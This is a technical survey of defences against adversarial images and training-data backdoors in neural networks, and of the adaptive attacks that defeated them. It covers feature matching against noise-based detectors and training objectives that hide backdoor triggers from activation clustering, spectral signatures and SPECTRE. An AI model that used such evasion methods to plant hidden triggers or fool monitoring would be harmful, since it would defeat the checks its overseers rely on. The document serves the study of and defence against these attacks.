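To pass, an adversarial image needs a normal lead and normal sensitivity to noise. Tramèr and colleagues got the first by copying it. They picked a genuine photograph x_t with a different label and looked for an altered image x′, within the same pixel limit, that made

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

as small as possible. If the genuine photograph has a lead of 10, a good match has a lead of about 10 too. The attack fooled the classifier every time. The version of the detector with one source of noise caught 17% of the images. The version with ten sources caught only 10%, which Tramèr and colleagues put down to the looser thresholds it needs to keep the same false positive rate.

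The detector could still catch some altered images because the objective did not account for how an image behaves under noise. Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the matching objective over noisy copies of x′, so that x′ would keep the benign image's scores when the detector added noise. Detection fell to 0%, below the false positive rate, which means the detector flagged altered images less often than genuine photographs.

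Sabour, Cao and colleagues introduced the idea of matching in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016). They started with a source image and a "guide" image of something else, and altered the source until its activations at a chosen layer were as close as possible to the guide's. They did not optimize for a particular label, but the network gave the altered image the guide's label for 95 of 100 random pairs, and never the source's. Shafahi and colleagues later used nearly the same objective to make their poisoned dog photo.

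They also checked whether the resulting activations looked unusual, since detectors rely on that. In the targeted layer, the altered images had activations typical of those near the guide's, but adversarial images made only to get a wrong label had activations that fitted poorly with those of their nearest neighbours. This may be why so many detectors did well in their first tests. Most standard attacks aim only for a wrong label, and nothing in their objectives makes the rest of the activations look normal.

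Matching did not always work on handwritten digits and low-resolution images, where Sabour and colleagues sometimes had to allow changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. It also works best at the layer the attacker chooses. When Sabour and colleagues reconstructed pictures from the activations of different layers, those from early layers still resembled the source, while those from later layers resembled the guide. A detector that reads only the class scores misses this mismatch.

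Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently broke the same detector with a very similar attack. They matched their images' scores, with and without noise, to the average scores of a whole class instead of the scores of one photograph. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector caught at most 2.2% of their images at any of four noise levels. When they repeated the noise-averaged attack that Roth and colleagues had used, the detector still caught 69% and 88% of the images at the two highest noise levels, which supports the explanation that robustness to noise was not enough to evade it.

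Hosseini and colleagues then tried to repair the detector by replacing the formula with a small neural network that takes the clean and noisy scores as input. They trained it on their matching attack. It caught 62.7% of new images from that attack, but only 1.7% once the attacker included the new detector in the objective. They next alternated between attacking the detector and retraining it. The final version caught 83.1% of the original matching attack and 2.9% of fresh attacks aimed at it, again with 5% false positives. Unlike Metzen and colleagues' hardened detector, it did not withstand the kind of attack used in its training. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that class scores cannot be used to detect adversarial examples, but that is a broad conclusion to draw from one network and one set of small images.

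### Why the designers' own adaptive test missed it

Roth and colleagues based their adaptive attack on the one Carlini and Wagner used to beat the dropout detector. This was reasonable, since both detectors rely on randomness that the attacker can't predict. The attack handled the randomness, but its objective rewarded extra confidence. That helps against the dropout detector, which only checks whether the network's answers vary, because a label with a large lead tends to keep it in every random version of the network. In the noise test, extra confidence raises s₂, which exposes the attack.

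They had also tried the most obvious alternative, optimising directly against the detector's statistic, but it worked less well than averaging over noise. Tramèr and colleagues later found undetected images for the same type of network within the same pixel limit, so the weaker result must have come from the difficulty of finding such images, as the 60% for dropout had.

Roth and colleagues reported little besides detection rates and accuracy for this test. If they had also compared the attacked images' s₁ and s₂ with those of genuine photographs, the excess confidence would probably have been easy to see.

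### Thirteen defences with the same problem

Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they studied, including the noise test. They chose from defences accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, usually taking one for each type of idea, so the sample can't give a failure rate for defences in general. But they did not choose the defences for their failures, and they reported every one they selected. The designers of twelve of the defences replied and confirmed the results.

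By 2020, unlike in 2017, nearly all designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, and most of the thirteen defences had been tested this way. Tramèr and colleagues did better without new attack techniques. They found that designers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own, as had happened with the noise test.

Matching also worked against a very different defence, which combined a classifier that scored how well each label could explain an image with a detector that rejected unusual sets of probabilities. On CIFAR, the system took activations from a separate, previously trained network as input instead of pixels. Tramèr and colleagues made an image's activations match those of a genuine photograph from another class, and every attack succeeded.

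A detector by Hu and colleagues came closer to fixing the noise test's weakness. It rejected images that were unstable under noise, and also images that took too many steps to turn into adversarial ones, on the grounds that the network was too confident about them. Tramèr and colleagues made a high-confidence adversarial image and then blended it with the original until it passed both checks. On CIFAR, this attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% with no detections. Checking confidence and stability separately was not enough, because an image can pass both checks and still get the wrong label.

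### Classifiers trained to resist small changes

All the attacks on the noise test used ordinary classifiers. Matching a benign image may be much harder against a classifier that has had adversarial training, which repeatedly finds the most damaging small change to each training image and teaches the network to label the changed image correctly. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found that in an ordinary network they could bring an image's last-hidden-layer activations close to those of almost any other image while hardly changing the picture. In an adversarially trained network, they couldn't get close until they allowed changes much larger than those used in training. When they removed the limit, the altered picture also came to look like the other image to a person.

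If this holds generally, the network can't represent an image the way it represents a dog unless the image looks something like a dog. Tramèr and colleagues accept that their matching attack would probably fail against such a classifier, and they leave open how well the noise test would work with one.

But Engstrom and colleagues tested matching but not detection, and an attacker doesn't need a close match, only a wrong label and scores below the thresholds. Adversarial training doesn't prevent all wrong labels either. In Roth and colleagues' comparison, an adversarially trained version of their best network correctly labeled 87.3% of clean images and 55.2% of attacked ones. A noise test added to that network would have to catch the attacks that still succeed, which might look quite different from attacks on an ordinary network.

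The closest test in the 2020 study was of adversarially trained detectors, one for each label. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defence to withstand attack, and it did better than most. At a 5% false-positive rate, their attack lowered its accuracy on adversarial examples from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in the other. Even the better version did worse than ordinary adversarial training without detectors.

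Later designers report more success. *Attack as Defense* (2021) presents a detector based on how easily a further attack can change an image's label, and combines it with adversarial training and a second detector for large distortions. In its adaptive tests on CIFAR, the attack success rate fell from 72% to 0%. Tramèr and colleagues left open the possibility of such a combination, but the 0% figure, like the earlier 71.4%, comes from the designers' own attacks. *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022) includes a useful test with the score-matching attack from the 2020 study, but this is also a reused attack.

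A more recent detector checks whether a network's layers are consistent with each other. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, trained small networks on clean images to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. A large reconstruction error suggests that the layers are inconsistent. This could expose the mismatch that Sabour and colleagues saw between early and late layers, so an attacker would have to keep several layers consistent instead of matching one. Yun and colleagues note that the detector can also be added to an adversarially trained classifier.

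Papers on activation-based detectors now often include attacks on the detector as well as the classifier, as *GraphRectify* (2026) does. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) goes further and uses activation matching to train its defence. It leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network, the verifier, on images designed to fool the classifier, mislead the verifier and produce activations typical of the wrong class. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives too little probability to the classifier's label.

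At a false positive rate of about 5% on CIFAR, the verifier missed 57% of successful attacks on the classifier when the attacker had the pixel limit used in training. It missed 96% when the limit applied to total distortion instead. The second limit also allowed larger changes: its maximum total distortion was 3.0, while changing every value in a CIFAR image by the full 8 steps allowed under the first limit gives about 1.7. The increase from 57% to 96% therefore doesn't show how much was due to the new type of change and how much to its size.

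Vashagh and Razavi-Far also trained a verifier without the matching term. They found that most of the improvement over older detectors came from training against attacks on the verifier itself, while the matching term mainly helped accuracy on clean images.

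## Activation clustering and spectral signatures against an attacker who trains the model

The attackers who beat the noise test and the ten detectors of 2017 changed only the image. An attacker who wants a backdoor has to change the network, either by adding poisoned examples to its training data or by running the training. In 2018, two groups proposed activation clustering and spectral signatures, which use activations to find the poisoned examples. Both methods worked almost perfectly in their designers' tests. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, trained networks in which both methods failed, but their attacker ran the training, a case both groups had explicitly ruled out.

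In the two 2018 papers, the defender has labelled training data from sources that may be dishonest. Some images carry a trigger and a false label, but the defender doesn't know which images, what the trigger looks like, or which label the attacker chose. Without known bad examples, the defender can't train a probe in the usual way. Both methods first train a network on all the data, including the poisoned images. They then run the same data through the network and check, one label at a time, whether some examples have activations unlike the rest. This can only work if latent separability holds.

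### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned from the traffic-sign backdoor of Gu and colleagues. A network with that backdoor gives the label "speed limit" both to a genuine speed-limit sign and to a stop sign with a Post-it, but for different reasons. In one case it has picked up the features of a speed-limit sign, and in the other those of a stop sign and a Post-it. Chen and colleagues expected the activations to reflect this difference. Their method has five steps:

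1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the activations by label.
4. Compress each example's activations to about ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently of each other.
5. Split each label's examples into two groups with k-means. This algorithm places two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until nothing changes.

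K-means produces two groups even when a label has no poison, so the defender still has to decide whether either group is poisoned. The most reliable of the three methods Chen and colleagues tried was to train a new network without one group and then have it label that group. The new network gives most genuine images their original label, but it tends to recognise stop signs with Post-its as stop signs because it has never learned the trigger. The group's score is the number of images that keep their label divided by the number that get the most common other label, and a group that scores below 1 counts as poisoned.

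The other two methods don't require training a second network. One uses the size of the smaller group, because clean classes tend to split about evenly while poison forms a small group of its own. The second uses the silhouette score, which measures how much closer examples are to their own group than to the other group. The table gives each measure's range over ten classes of digits, traffic signs and film reviews, which Chen and colleagues tested with and without poison.

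| Measure | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling score | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 315.5 |
| Share of examples in the smaller group | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |

Only the relabelling score separates poisoned classes from clean ones by a comfortable margin. The silhouette scores overlap. The group sizes nearly overlap too, because one class of warning signs had 30% poison and two clean classes of digits happened to split 70 to 30.

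When Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of each class of MNIST digits, clustering the activations sorted 99.97% of the examples correctly into poisoned and clean. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so the separation came from what the network had learned. Activation clustering was 100% accurate on American traffic signs and on film reviews, where the researchers had added a made-up signature to positive reviews and labelled them negative. It also worked on a class with more natural variety, with 99.9% accuracy when they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6.

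These attacks were all static, and most used a lot of poison, between 10% and 33% of the target class. Chen and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the method. That attacker would have to make poisoned images whose activations resemble those of the target class, without knowing which architecture and training settings the defender will choose. They saw no obvious way to do this but called for further work.

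### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, begin in the same way but score each example instead of forming groups. For each label, they find the direction in activation space along which the examples vary most. The score of example xᵢ is

score(xᵢ) = ((f(xᵢ) − m) · v)²

where f(xᵢ) is its list of activations, m is the average over all examples with that label, and v is a vector of length 1 in the direction of greatest variance. The dot product measures how far the example lies from the average along v. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector of adversarial images had looked for trouble in the directions where ordinary images hardly vary. Tran and colleagues look in the direction where the mixture of clean and poisoned images varies most, because a large enough group of outliers stretches the data towards itself.

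The defender supplies an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples, removes the highest-scoring examples from each label (1.5 times the bound), and retrains the network from scratch.

Suppose that ten images share a label, that two of them are poisoned, and that the layer has only two activations.

| Images | Activations | Minus the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 clean | (1, 0) | (−1, −2) | 4 |
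| 2 clean | (1, 2) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| 2 clean | (3, 0) | (1, −2) | 4 |
| 2 clean | (3, 2) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 1 poisoned | (1, 6) | (−1, 4) | 16 |
| 1 poisoned | (3, 6) | (1, 4) | 16 |

The average is (2, 2). The two activations are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 4.8, so v points along the second activation. Each score is therefore the square of the second number in the third column. With an upper bound of two, the defender removes the three highest scorers: both poisoned images and one clean image with a score of 4.

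The method always throws out clean images, since it removes the same number from every class. With a bound of 500 on CIFAR, it discards 750 images from each of the ten classes, and at most 500 of those 7,500 images are poisoned. That many false alarms would make a monitor useless, but they are tolerable when cleaning a training set. In the designers' tests, accuracy on clean images was between 92% and 93% both before and after filtering.

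Those tests used CIFAR, which has 5,000 training images per class, and added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. The triggers were small marks, in some cases a single changed pixel. In nine of the sixteen main runs, the filter removed every poisoned image. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. The two runs with the most poisoned images left were those where the backdoor had worked least well before filtering, so a weak backdoor may leave a weaker trace. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also notes that a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR can leave poisoned and clean activations poorly separated.

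Tran and colleagues also tried the method on raw pixels, where the signal was too weak to detect. Like Chen and colleagues, they merged classes to see whether natural variety within a class would hide the poisoned examples. The filter still worked when they combined cats and dogs into a single "pets" class.

### How large the gap has to be

Spectral signatures comes with a guarantee. Let ε be the share of a label's examples that are poisoned, and let σ² be a limit on how much the clean examples, or the poisoned ones, vary among themselves in any direction. The guarantee applies if

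‖average clean activations − average poisoned activations‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

In that case, there is a threshold with less than a fraction ε of the clean examples scoring above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples scoring below it.

To see why, take any direction and call the distance between the two averages along it the gap. The variance of the whole mixture in that direction is

(1 − ε) × clean variance + ε × poisoned variance + ε(1 − ε) × gap²

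If the gap is large, the last term outweighs the other two, so the direction of greatest variance points roughly from the clean average to the poisoned one. Scores along that direction separate the groups. In the example above, ε is 0.2 and the gap along the second activation is 5, so the last term contributes 4 of the 4.8.

The required gap grows as the poison gets rarer. At 10% poison it is about 7.7 times σ, and at 1% about 24.5 times.

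The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the small example the squared gap is 25 and the condition requires 30, yet the scores separate the groups perfectly. The same seems to hold for real networks. The gaps in two of Tran and colleagues' attacks are about half and two thirds of what the condition requires, according to a rough calculation from their published measurements. The good results on CIFAR are therefore mostly an empirical finding that the theorem helps to explain.

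The theorem also doesn't establish whether training will produce a gap. Tran and colleagues argue that it should, because the trigger alone is enough to determine the label, so training favors amplifying it. When they added poisoned pictures of cars to the cat class, the spread along the leading direction nearly doubled, while the spread along the second grew by about 16%. They concluded that anyone designing an undetectable backdoor would have to rule out such a signature or show that training never creates one. An attacker who chooses the training objective can try to rule out the signature directly.

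### A network trained to hide its backdoor

Tan and Shokri's attacker trains the network and adds a second, smaller network called a discriminator. The discriminator reads the activations of one hidden layer and guesses whether the input carried the trigger, so it is an activation probe. The attacker adjusts the main network to make

ℓ_label − λ × ℓ_discriminator

as small as possible over the training data. The first term falls as the network gives more of the labels the attacker wants, which are the correct ones for clean images and the target label for images with the trigger. The second, ℓ_discriminator, is the discriminator's error, and because of the minus sign the main network gains when that error rises. The constant λ sets how much hiding counts relative to labelling. Meanwhile, the discriminator trains to make its own error as small as possible, so whenever it finds a difference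 between clean and triggered activations, the main network gets a reason to remove it.

The attack on the noise test altered an image until its scores matched those of one genuine photograph, whereas Tan and Shokri alter the network until the triggered images as a group have nearly the same activations as the clean ones, which is latent indistinguishability. In the small example, this would be like moving the poisoned images from (1, 6) and (3, 6) to (1, 2) and (3, 2). The direction of greatest variance would then switch to the first activation, and all ten images would get a score of exactly 1.

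They tested the attack on CIFAR and on about 52,000 photographs of German traffic signs, with two standard image networks, DenseNet and VGG. The trigger was a white square in the corner. For comparison, they also trained each network normally on the same poisoned data, which gives a static attack. The table shows each defence's result against the static attack, then against the adaptive one. Cluster agreement is the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if the two groups found by k-means match the clean and poisoned images exactly, and about 0 if they match no better than chance.

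| Network and data | Poison left by spectral filter | Attack success after filtering and retraining | Cluster agreement | Attack success after removing one cluster and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR | 1.7% → 63.0% | 1.1% → 97.3% | 0.979 → 0.182 | 1.7% → 76.4% |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 1.5% → 68.5% | 0.0% → 89.9% | 0.997 → 0.271 | 0.0% → 91.4% |
| VGG, CIFAR | 2.4% → 46.9% | 1.5% → 97.3% | 0.998 → 0.0006 | 1.9% → 96.2% |
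| VGG, traffic signs | 0.6% → 54.4% | 0.3% → 90.3% | 0.997 → 0.642 | 1.1% → 74.3% |

Tan and Shokri favored the defender in both tests. They gave the spectral filter the true share of poisoned images, and for activation clustering they assumed the defender always removes the cluster with more poison.

On CIFAR, the filter did not do much better or worse than removing images at random. There, 31% of the images with the target label were poisoned, so the filter removed about 46% of that class. Removing that many at random would have left about 54% of the poison, and the filter left 47% in one network and 63% in the other. On the traffic signs, 46% of the class was poisoned, and the filter removed 69% of the class. Random removal would have left 31% of the poison, but the filter left 54% and 69% in the two networks. It did worse than chance because the poisoned images tended to score lower than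 the clean ones. Kernel density had the same problem with adversarial photographs on CIFAR.

This also means that the attack left a difference between the two groups. If poisoned traffic signs tend to have unusually low scores, a defender who knew to look for low scores could still learn something. The cluster agreement of 0.642 for VGG on traffic signs is more direct evidence of a remaining difference, since k-means recovered much of the true grouping without labels.

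Even so, the network retrained after that clustering gave the attacker's label 74.3% of the time. A filter has to remove nearly all of the poison, because a small remainder can plant the backdoor again. Tran and colleagues had needed only 250 poisoned images in a training set of about 50,000. A defender who only wants to know whether a network has a backdoor, so as to reject it, needs to find much less of the poison. For this, an agreement of 0.642 could be quite useful, though the defender would have to recognise the smaller cluster as suspicious without knowing which examples were poisoned.

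A stricter test of whether clean and triggered activations are indistinguishable would have been to freeze the finished network, collect both kinds of activations, and train a new discriminator on them. The discriminator used in training can fail because the two groups really are alike, or because it is too small or hasn't kept up with changes in the network. Spectral signatures and activation clustering can't show which explanation is right, because each looks for one particular kind of difference and neither uses examples labelled as clean or triggered.

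Tan and Shokri also attacked a defence by Wang and colleagues that repairs the network instead of the data. It compares each neuron's average activation on clean and triggered inputs, then removes neurons, largest difference first, until the backdoor stops working. The defender normally has to reconstruct the trigger first, but Tan and Shokri supplied the real one. Pruning removed the backdoor that their adaptive attack had put in the VGG network for CIFAR, but by then the network's accuracy had fallen to 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

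They also built an attack aimed only at pruning, which trains the network to keep the activations of the backdoor's neurons very small. Pruning a DenseNet traffic-sign classifier then removed useful neurons first, and the attack success rate rose as accuracy collapsed.

The evidence on pruning is weaker than that on the two filters. In two of the four combinations of network and data, pruning also failed against the static attack, because accuracy dropped below 40% before the backdoor was gone. Tan and Shokri left out those two combinations. The general attack also needed far more training to evade pruning than to evade the filters.

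### Whose network the defender reads

Tan and Shokri's attack depended on controlling training, and neither activation clustering nor spectral signatures was designed for an attacker who can do that. Their own explanation, that earlier defences implicitly assumed an attacker unaware of the detection algorithm, is only partly right. The attacker in Tran and colleagues' threat model has access to the training data and knows the network's architecture and the training algorithm, but "does not train the model". Chen and colleagues let the attacker alter some training examples and their labels, but not the training process or the final model. An attacker with the same limits could know everything about spectral signatures and still be unable to add a term to the training objective.

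Tan and Shokri's defender has the poisoned data and a network from the attacker. The defender uses that network's activations to filter the data, then trains a new network on what remains. But a defender who can train a new network could have started by training one on the poisoned data, as both original methods do, and used its activations instead. The static results in the table show roughly what would have happened, because those networks were trained in the ordinary way on the same poisoned data. For DenseNet on CIFAR, the filter would have left 1.7% of the poison, and the attack would have succeeded 1.1% of the time.

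The scenario is also odd because a dishonest firm that trains a network for a customer has no reason to hand over the poisoned examples. It could supply the backdoored network with a clean data set, and there would be nothing for either filter to find. The customer would be safe after retraining from scratch on that data, but not if they used the network as delivered.

The experiments therefore don't refute spectral signatures or activation clustering as their designers specified them. The theorem holds whenever the gap is large enough, and the evidence that ordinary training on the usual kinds of poison produces a gap still stands. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) still uses spectral signatures as specified, first training a model of program code on the suspect data. The earlier attacks left open whether an attacker who supplies only the data could also close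 the gap. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) took up that question in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*.

Tan and Shokri did show that a network can respond to a backdoor trigger without producing separate groups of activations. A stop sign with a Post-it as the trigger can end up with nearly the same activations as a genuine speed-limit sign. Tran and colleagues had earlier presented spectral signatures as a property of all backdoor attacks known at the time.

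This matters for anyone who receives a finished network and wants to screen inputs by its activations. Chen and colleagues' threat model excludes that case, but their introduction mentions the risk to people who use models trained by third parties. They also released their method in a widely available IBM toolbox, so a customer could easily run it on a purchased network. A result of "no poison found" would mean little if the seller had trained the network to produce it.

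### Later attacks that control training

Two later attacks hid their backdoors more thoroughly. In *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2021), the attacker trains the trigger along with the network, replacing the white square with a faint pattern adapted to each image. Cluster agreement fell from 0.642 to 0.101 for VGG on traffic signs, Tan and Shokri's weakest case, and was below 0.04 for the other three combinations of network and dataset.

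Xia, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Backdoor Attacks with Multi-Level MMD Regularization*, chose a threat model that fits the attack better. Their defender has to tell triggered inputs from clean ones, given the parameters of a network that the attacker trained and about 200 images known to be clean. The attacker's training objective penalises the maximum mean discrepancy between clean and triggered activations, the same measure that Grosse and colleagues had used to look for adversarial images.

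Xia and colleagues tested activation clustering, spectral signatures and a third detector that checks how well a new input's activations fit the pattern of activations from known clean inputs. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of bad inputs a detector flags with the share of flagged inputs that are bad. Across the experiments, these scores fell from between 90% and 100% to between 60% and 70%. When half of the inputs are bad, a detector that flags everything scores 67%, so scores in this range may not show any ability to tell bad inputs from clean ones. In one test with equal numbers of clean and triggered images, activation clustering scored between 55% and 65%, depending on the layer.

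Hiding the backdoor only slightly reduced clean accuracy and attack success. At the strongest setting on CIFAR, average accuracy on clean images fell from 90.7% to 90.2%, and attack success fell from 99.3% to 99.2%.

The number of layers the attacker covered mattered. When Xia and colleagues penalised differences only in the last hidden layer, as most earlier attacks had done, the difference in an earlier layer sometimes grew. On CIFAR, the three detectors had average F1 scores of 96%, 99% and 87% when applied to that earlier layer. A defender who checked several layers would therefore have caught a backdoor that was missed at the last hidden layer. But once the attacker penalised differences at three depths, all three detectors failed at each of those depths. Checking more layers helps until the attacker includes them in the objective, much as combining three detectors of adversarial images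 had only raised the distortion an attacker needed.

Neural Cleanse, a detector also by Wang and colleagues that doesn't compare activations, still worked on Xia and colleagues' networks. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to any image, and it flags the network if one label needs an unusually small patch. A network with a patch-based backdoor has to respond to its trigger, so the search can find something like the trigger even when the activations look normal. The method was less reliable on Xia and colleagues' other data set, a collection of celebrity photographs, and it found nothing unusual in Doan and colleagues' networks, whose trigger is a different faint pattern for every image.

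An attacker may also leave traces in the network's parameters. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) notes that every backdoor changes the parameters in some way, and that attacks designed to hide in the activations commonly assume the attacker controls training. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured the traces that ten backdoor attacks leave in the images, the activations and the parameters. No type of attack left small traces in all three. The two attacks with the most control over the model left large traces in the activations, which suggests that control of training hides a backdoor only if the attacker uses that control to hide it. The ten did not include the attacks of Tan and Shokri, Doan and colleagues or Xia and colleagues, so it remains unclear how visible those would be to a defender who examined the parameters.

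## The same detectors against an attacker who supplies only some training data

Qi and colleagues let their attacker control only a small part of the training data, the same limit that the designers of activation clustering and spectral signatures had set. They found that even this attacker can greatly reduce the separation between poisoned and clean activations, enough to defeat four detectors on CIFAR. The reduction involved a tradeoff for the attacker and did not occur in every network.

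### Why poisoned examples usually stand out

Qi and colleagues offer two overlapping explanations. One is that the trigger becomes a dominant signal, because to label a picture of a truck "deer", the network has to respond more strongly to the trigger than to everything in the picture that points to a truck. This agrees with Tran and colleagues' argument that training amplifies the trigger.

In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured how strongly a trigger can control a network's output. They poisoned a traffic-sign data set with 200 images, 0.5% of the total, all from a single class. The trained network gave the attacker's label to 54.6% of images from all classes when they carried the trigger. The figure was 98.7% for random pictures that belonged to no class, so the trigger had its effect with almost no contribution from the rest of the image.

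The other explanation is that the network learns a shortcut. Recognising the trigger has little to do with recognising objects, so the network in effect learns two unrelated tasks, and nothing in training makes their activations similar.

Both explanations depend on a tight link between the trigger and the label. An attacker can weaken this link by supplying some images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The network then has to use the image's content as well as the trigger, and the activations of poisoned images become a mixture of the two. Qi and colleagues also varied the trigger from image to image to make the poisoned images less likely to form a compact group.

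Tang and colleagues had already tried a narrower version of this, called TaCT, in which the trigger works only on images from one chosen class. To catch 95% of the traffic-sign classes poisoned this way, activation clustering had to flag 77.5% of the clean ones, compared with none for an ordinary backdoor.

### SCAn and SPECTRE

Tang and colleagues responded to their own attack with a detector called SCAn. It treats an image's activations r as a sum of two parts:

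r = μ + e

Here μ is the average for the image's class, and e is natural variation, such as lighting or pose. SCAn assumes that this variation follows the same distribution in every class and estimates it from a small set of clean images. For each class, it then compares two descriptions of the data, one with a single average and one with two. The class's score is

J = Σ (d(r, μ)² − d(r, μⱼ)²)

where μⱼ is whichever of the two averages r belongs to, and d is distance measured relative to the natural variation. If a second average brings the images much closer to their centre than it does in other classes, SCAn flags the class. K-means also fits two centres, but it has no estimate of how much variety to expect. On the same traffic-sign test, SCAn flagged only 0.15% of clean classes.

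*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) improved spectral signatures instead. That method checks for outliers along the direction in which a class's activations vary most, but the poisoned images may stand out along a different one. Suppose clean activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. If 5% of the images are poisoned and lie 5 units from the clean mean in the second direction, the variances are 100 and 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 25 ≈ 2.2. Spectral signatures would use the first direction, where the poisoned images look normal.

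SPECTRE first estimates the average and spread of the clean images' activations, using a method that a small share of bad examples can't distort much. It then rescales the activations so that clean images vary equally in all directions. In the example, the variances become 1 and 2.2, so the poisoned direction stands out. The final score gives more weight to directions with more remaining variance, but doesn't rely on the top one alone. Like spectral signatures, SPECTRE needs an estimate of how many images are poisoned, but it removes images only from the class that looks most suspicious.

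Hayase and colleagues tested defenses against an attack that used 250 poisoned CIFAR images and a one-pixel trigger. Filtering with spectral signatures lowered the attack's success rate only from 89.0% to 88.0%, a much smaller drop than Tran and colleagues had reported for similar attacks. Filtering with SPECTRE lowered the success rate to 0.1%.

### Six earlier attacks and two adaptive ones

Qi and colleagues tested all four detectors on CIFAR with ResNet-20, a small image network. Each attack used 150 poisoned images, 0.3% of the training set. When randomly shifting and flipping the training images changed how well a detector worked, they reported the result that was better for the defender.

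The tests used six earlier attacks and two adaptive ones. BadNets uses a patch, as Gu and colleagues did, and Blend mixes a faint picture into the whole image. ISSBA and Dynamic give each image its own trigger. The clean-label attack poisons only images that already belong to the target class, and TaCT is Tang and colleagues' attack. The adaptive attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, build on Blend and on patches. The table shows each attack's success rate without a defence and the share of poisoned images each detector removed.

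| Attack | Success without defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Blend | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |
| ISSBA | 95.3% | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% |
| Dynamic | 97.5% | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% |
| Clean-label | 93.6% | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |
| TaCT | 96.5% | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% |
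| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

SPECTRE removed nearly all the poisoned samples from every earlier attack but almost none from the adaptive attacks. After the model was retrained on the filtered data, Adap-Blend still succeeded 69.0% of the time and Adap-Patch 94.8%.

Activation clustering removed none of the poisoned images from Blend or ISSBA, though neither attack was designed to evade it. Poison made up about 3% of the class in these tests, whereas Chen and colleagues' near-perfect results mostly came from classes with at least 10%. When Qi and colleagues doubled the poison to 300 images, activation clustering removed 85.3% of the poisoned images from Blend but still none from ISSBA. Both the type of attack and the amount of poison in the original tests had made the method look more effective than it was.

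SCAn's failure is harder to blame on careless testing. Tang and colleagues had run an adaptive attack that repeatedly adjusted the trigger, retrained the network and checked SCAn's score. After 10,000 rounds, which took a month on a machine with two graphics processors, the score had hardly changed. But the search varied only the trigger's appearance, not the rest of the TaCT attack. Qi and colleagues changed how the trigger related to the labels, so they needed no such search.

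### What concealment costs

Hiding the blended backdoor from detectors made it less reliable. Its success rate fell from 89.0% for ordinary Blend to 76.5% for Adap-Blend, and to as low as 56.5% when Qi and colleagues loosened the link between trigger and label still further. When they left out the correctly labelled trigger images altogether, the success rate returned to 89.0%, but SPECTRE then removed 67.3% of the poison. Adap-Patch lost much less reliability. In a comparison using the same triggers, it succeeded 98.8% of the time, against 100% for a version that made no attempt to loosen the link.

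The attacker also has to avoid using too little or too much poison. With 50 poisoned images, Adap-Blend succeeded only 18.1% of the time. With about 1,000, both adaptive attacks became much easier to detect, because the trigger appears so often that the network learns a strong signal for it anyway. Those 1,000 images are roughly a sixth of the target class, well within the range Chen and colleagues had used. An attacker who places a lot of poison may therefore be easier to catch.

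The network also matters, and in this setting the defender chooses it. With VGG-16 in place of ResNet-20, spectral signatures removed 59.3% of Adap-Blend's poison and 53.3% of Adap-Patch's, but SPECTRE still removed none.

The same group later tested SPECTRE on ResNet-18, which has about 40 times as many parameters as their version of ResNet-20, despite the lower number in its name. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports that SPECTRE caught 90.2% of Adap-Blend's poison and 77.8% of Adap-Patch's on CIFAR. Part of the improvement may come from a looser setting, since SPECTRE discarded 2.0% of clean images in this test and 0.5% in the earlier one. But the group's plots of the activations also show much clearer separation between poisoned and clean images in the larger network.

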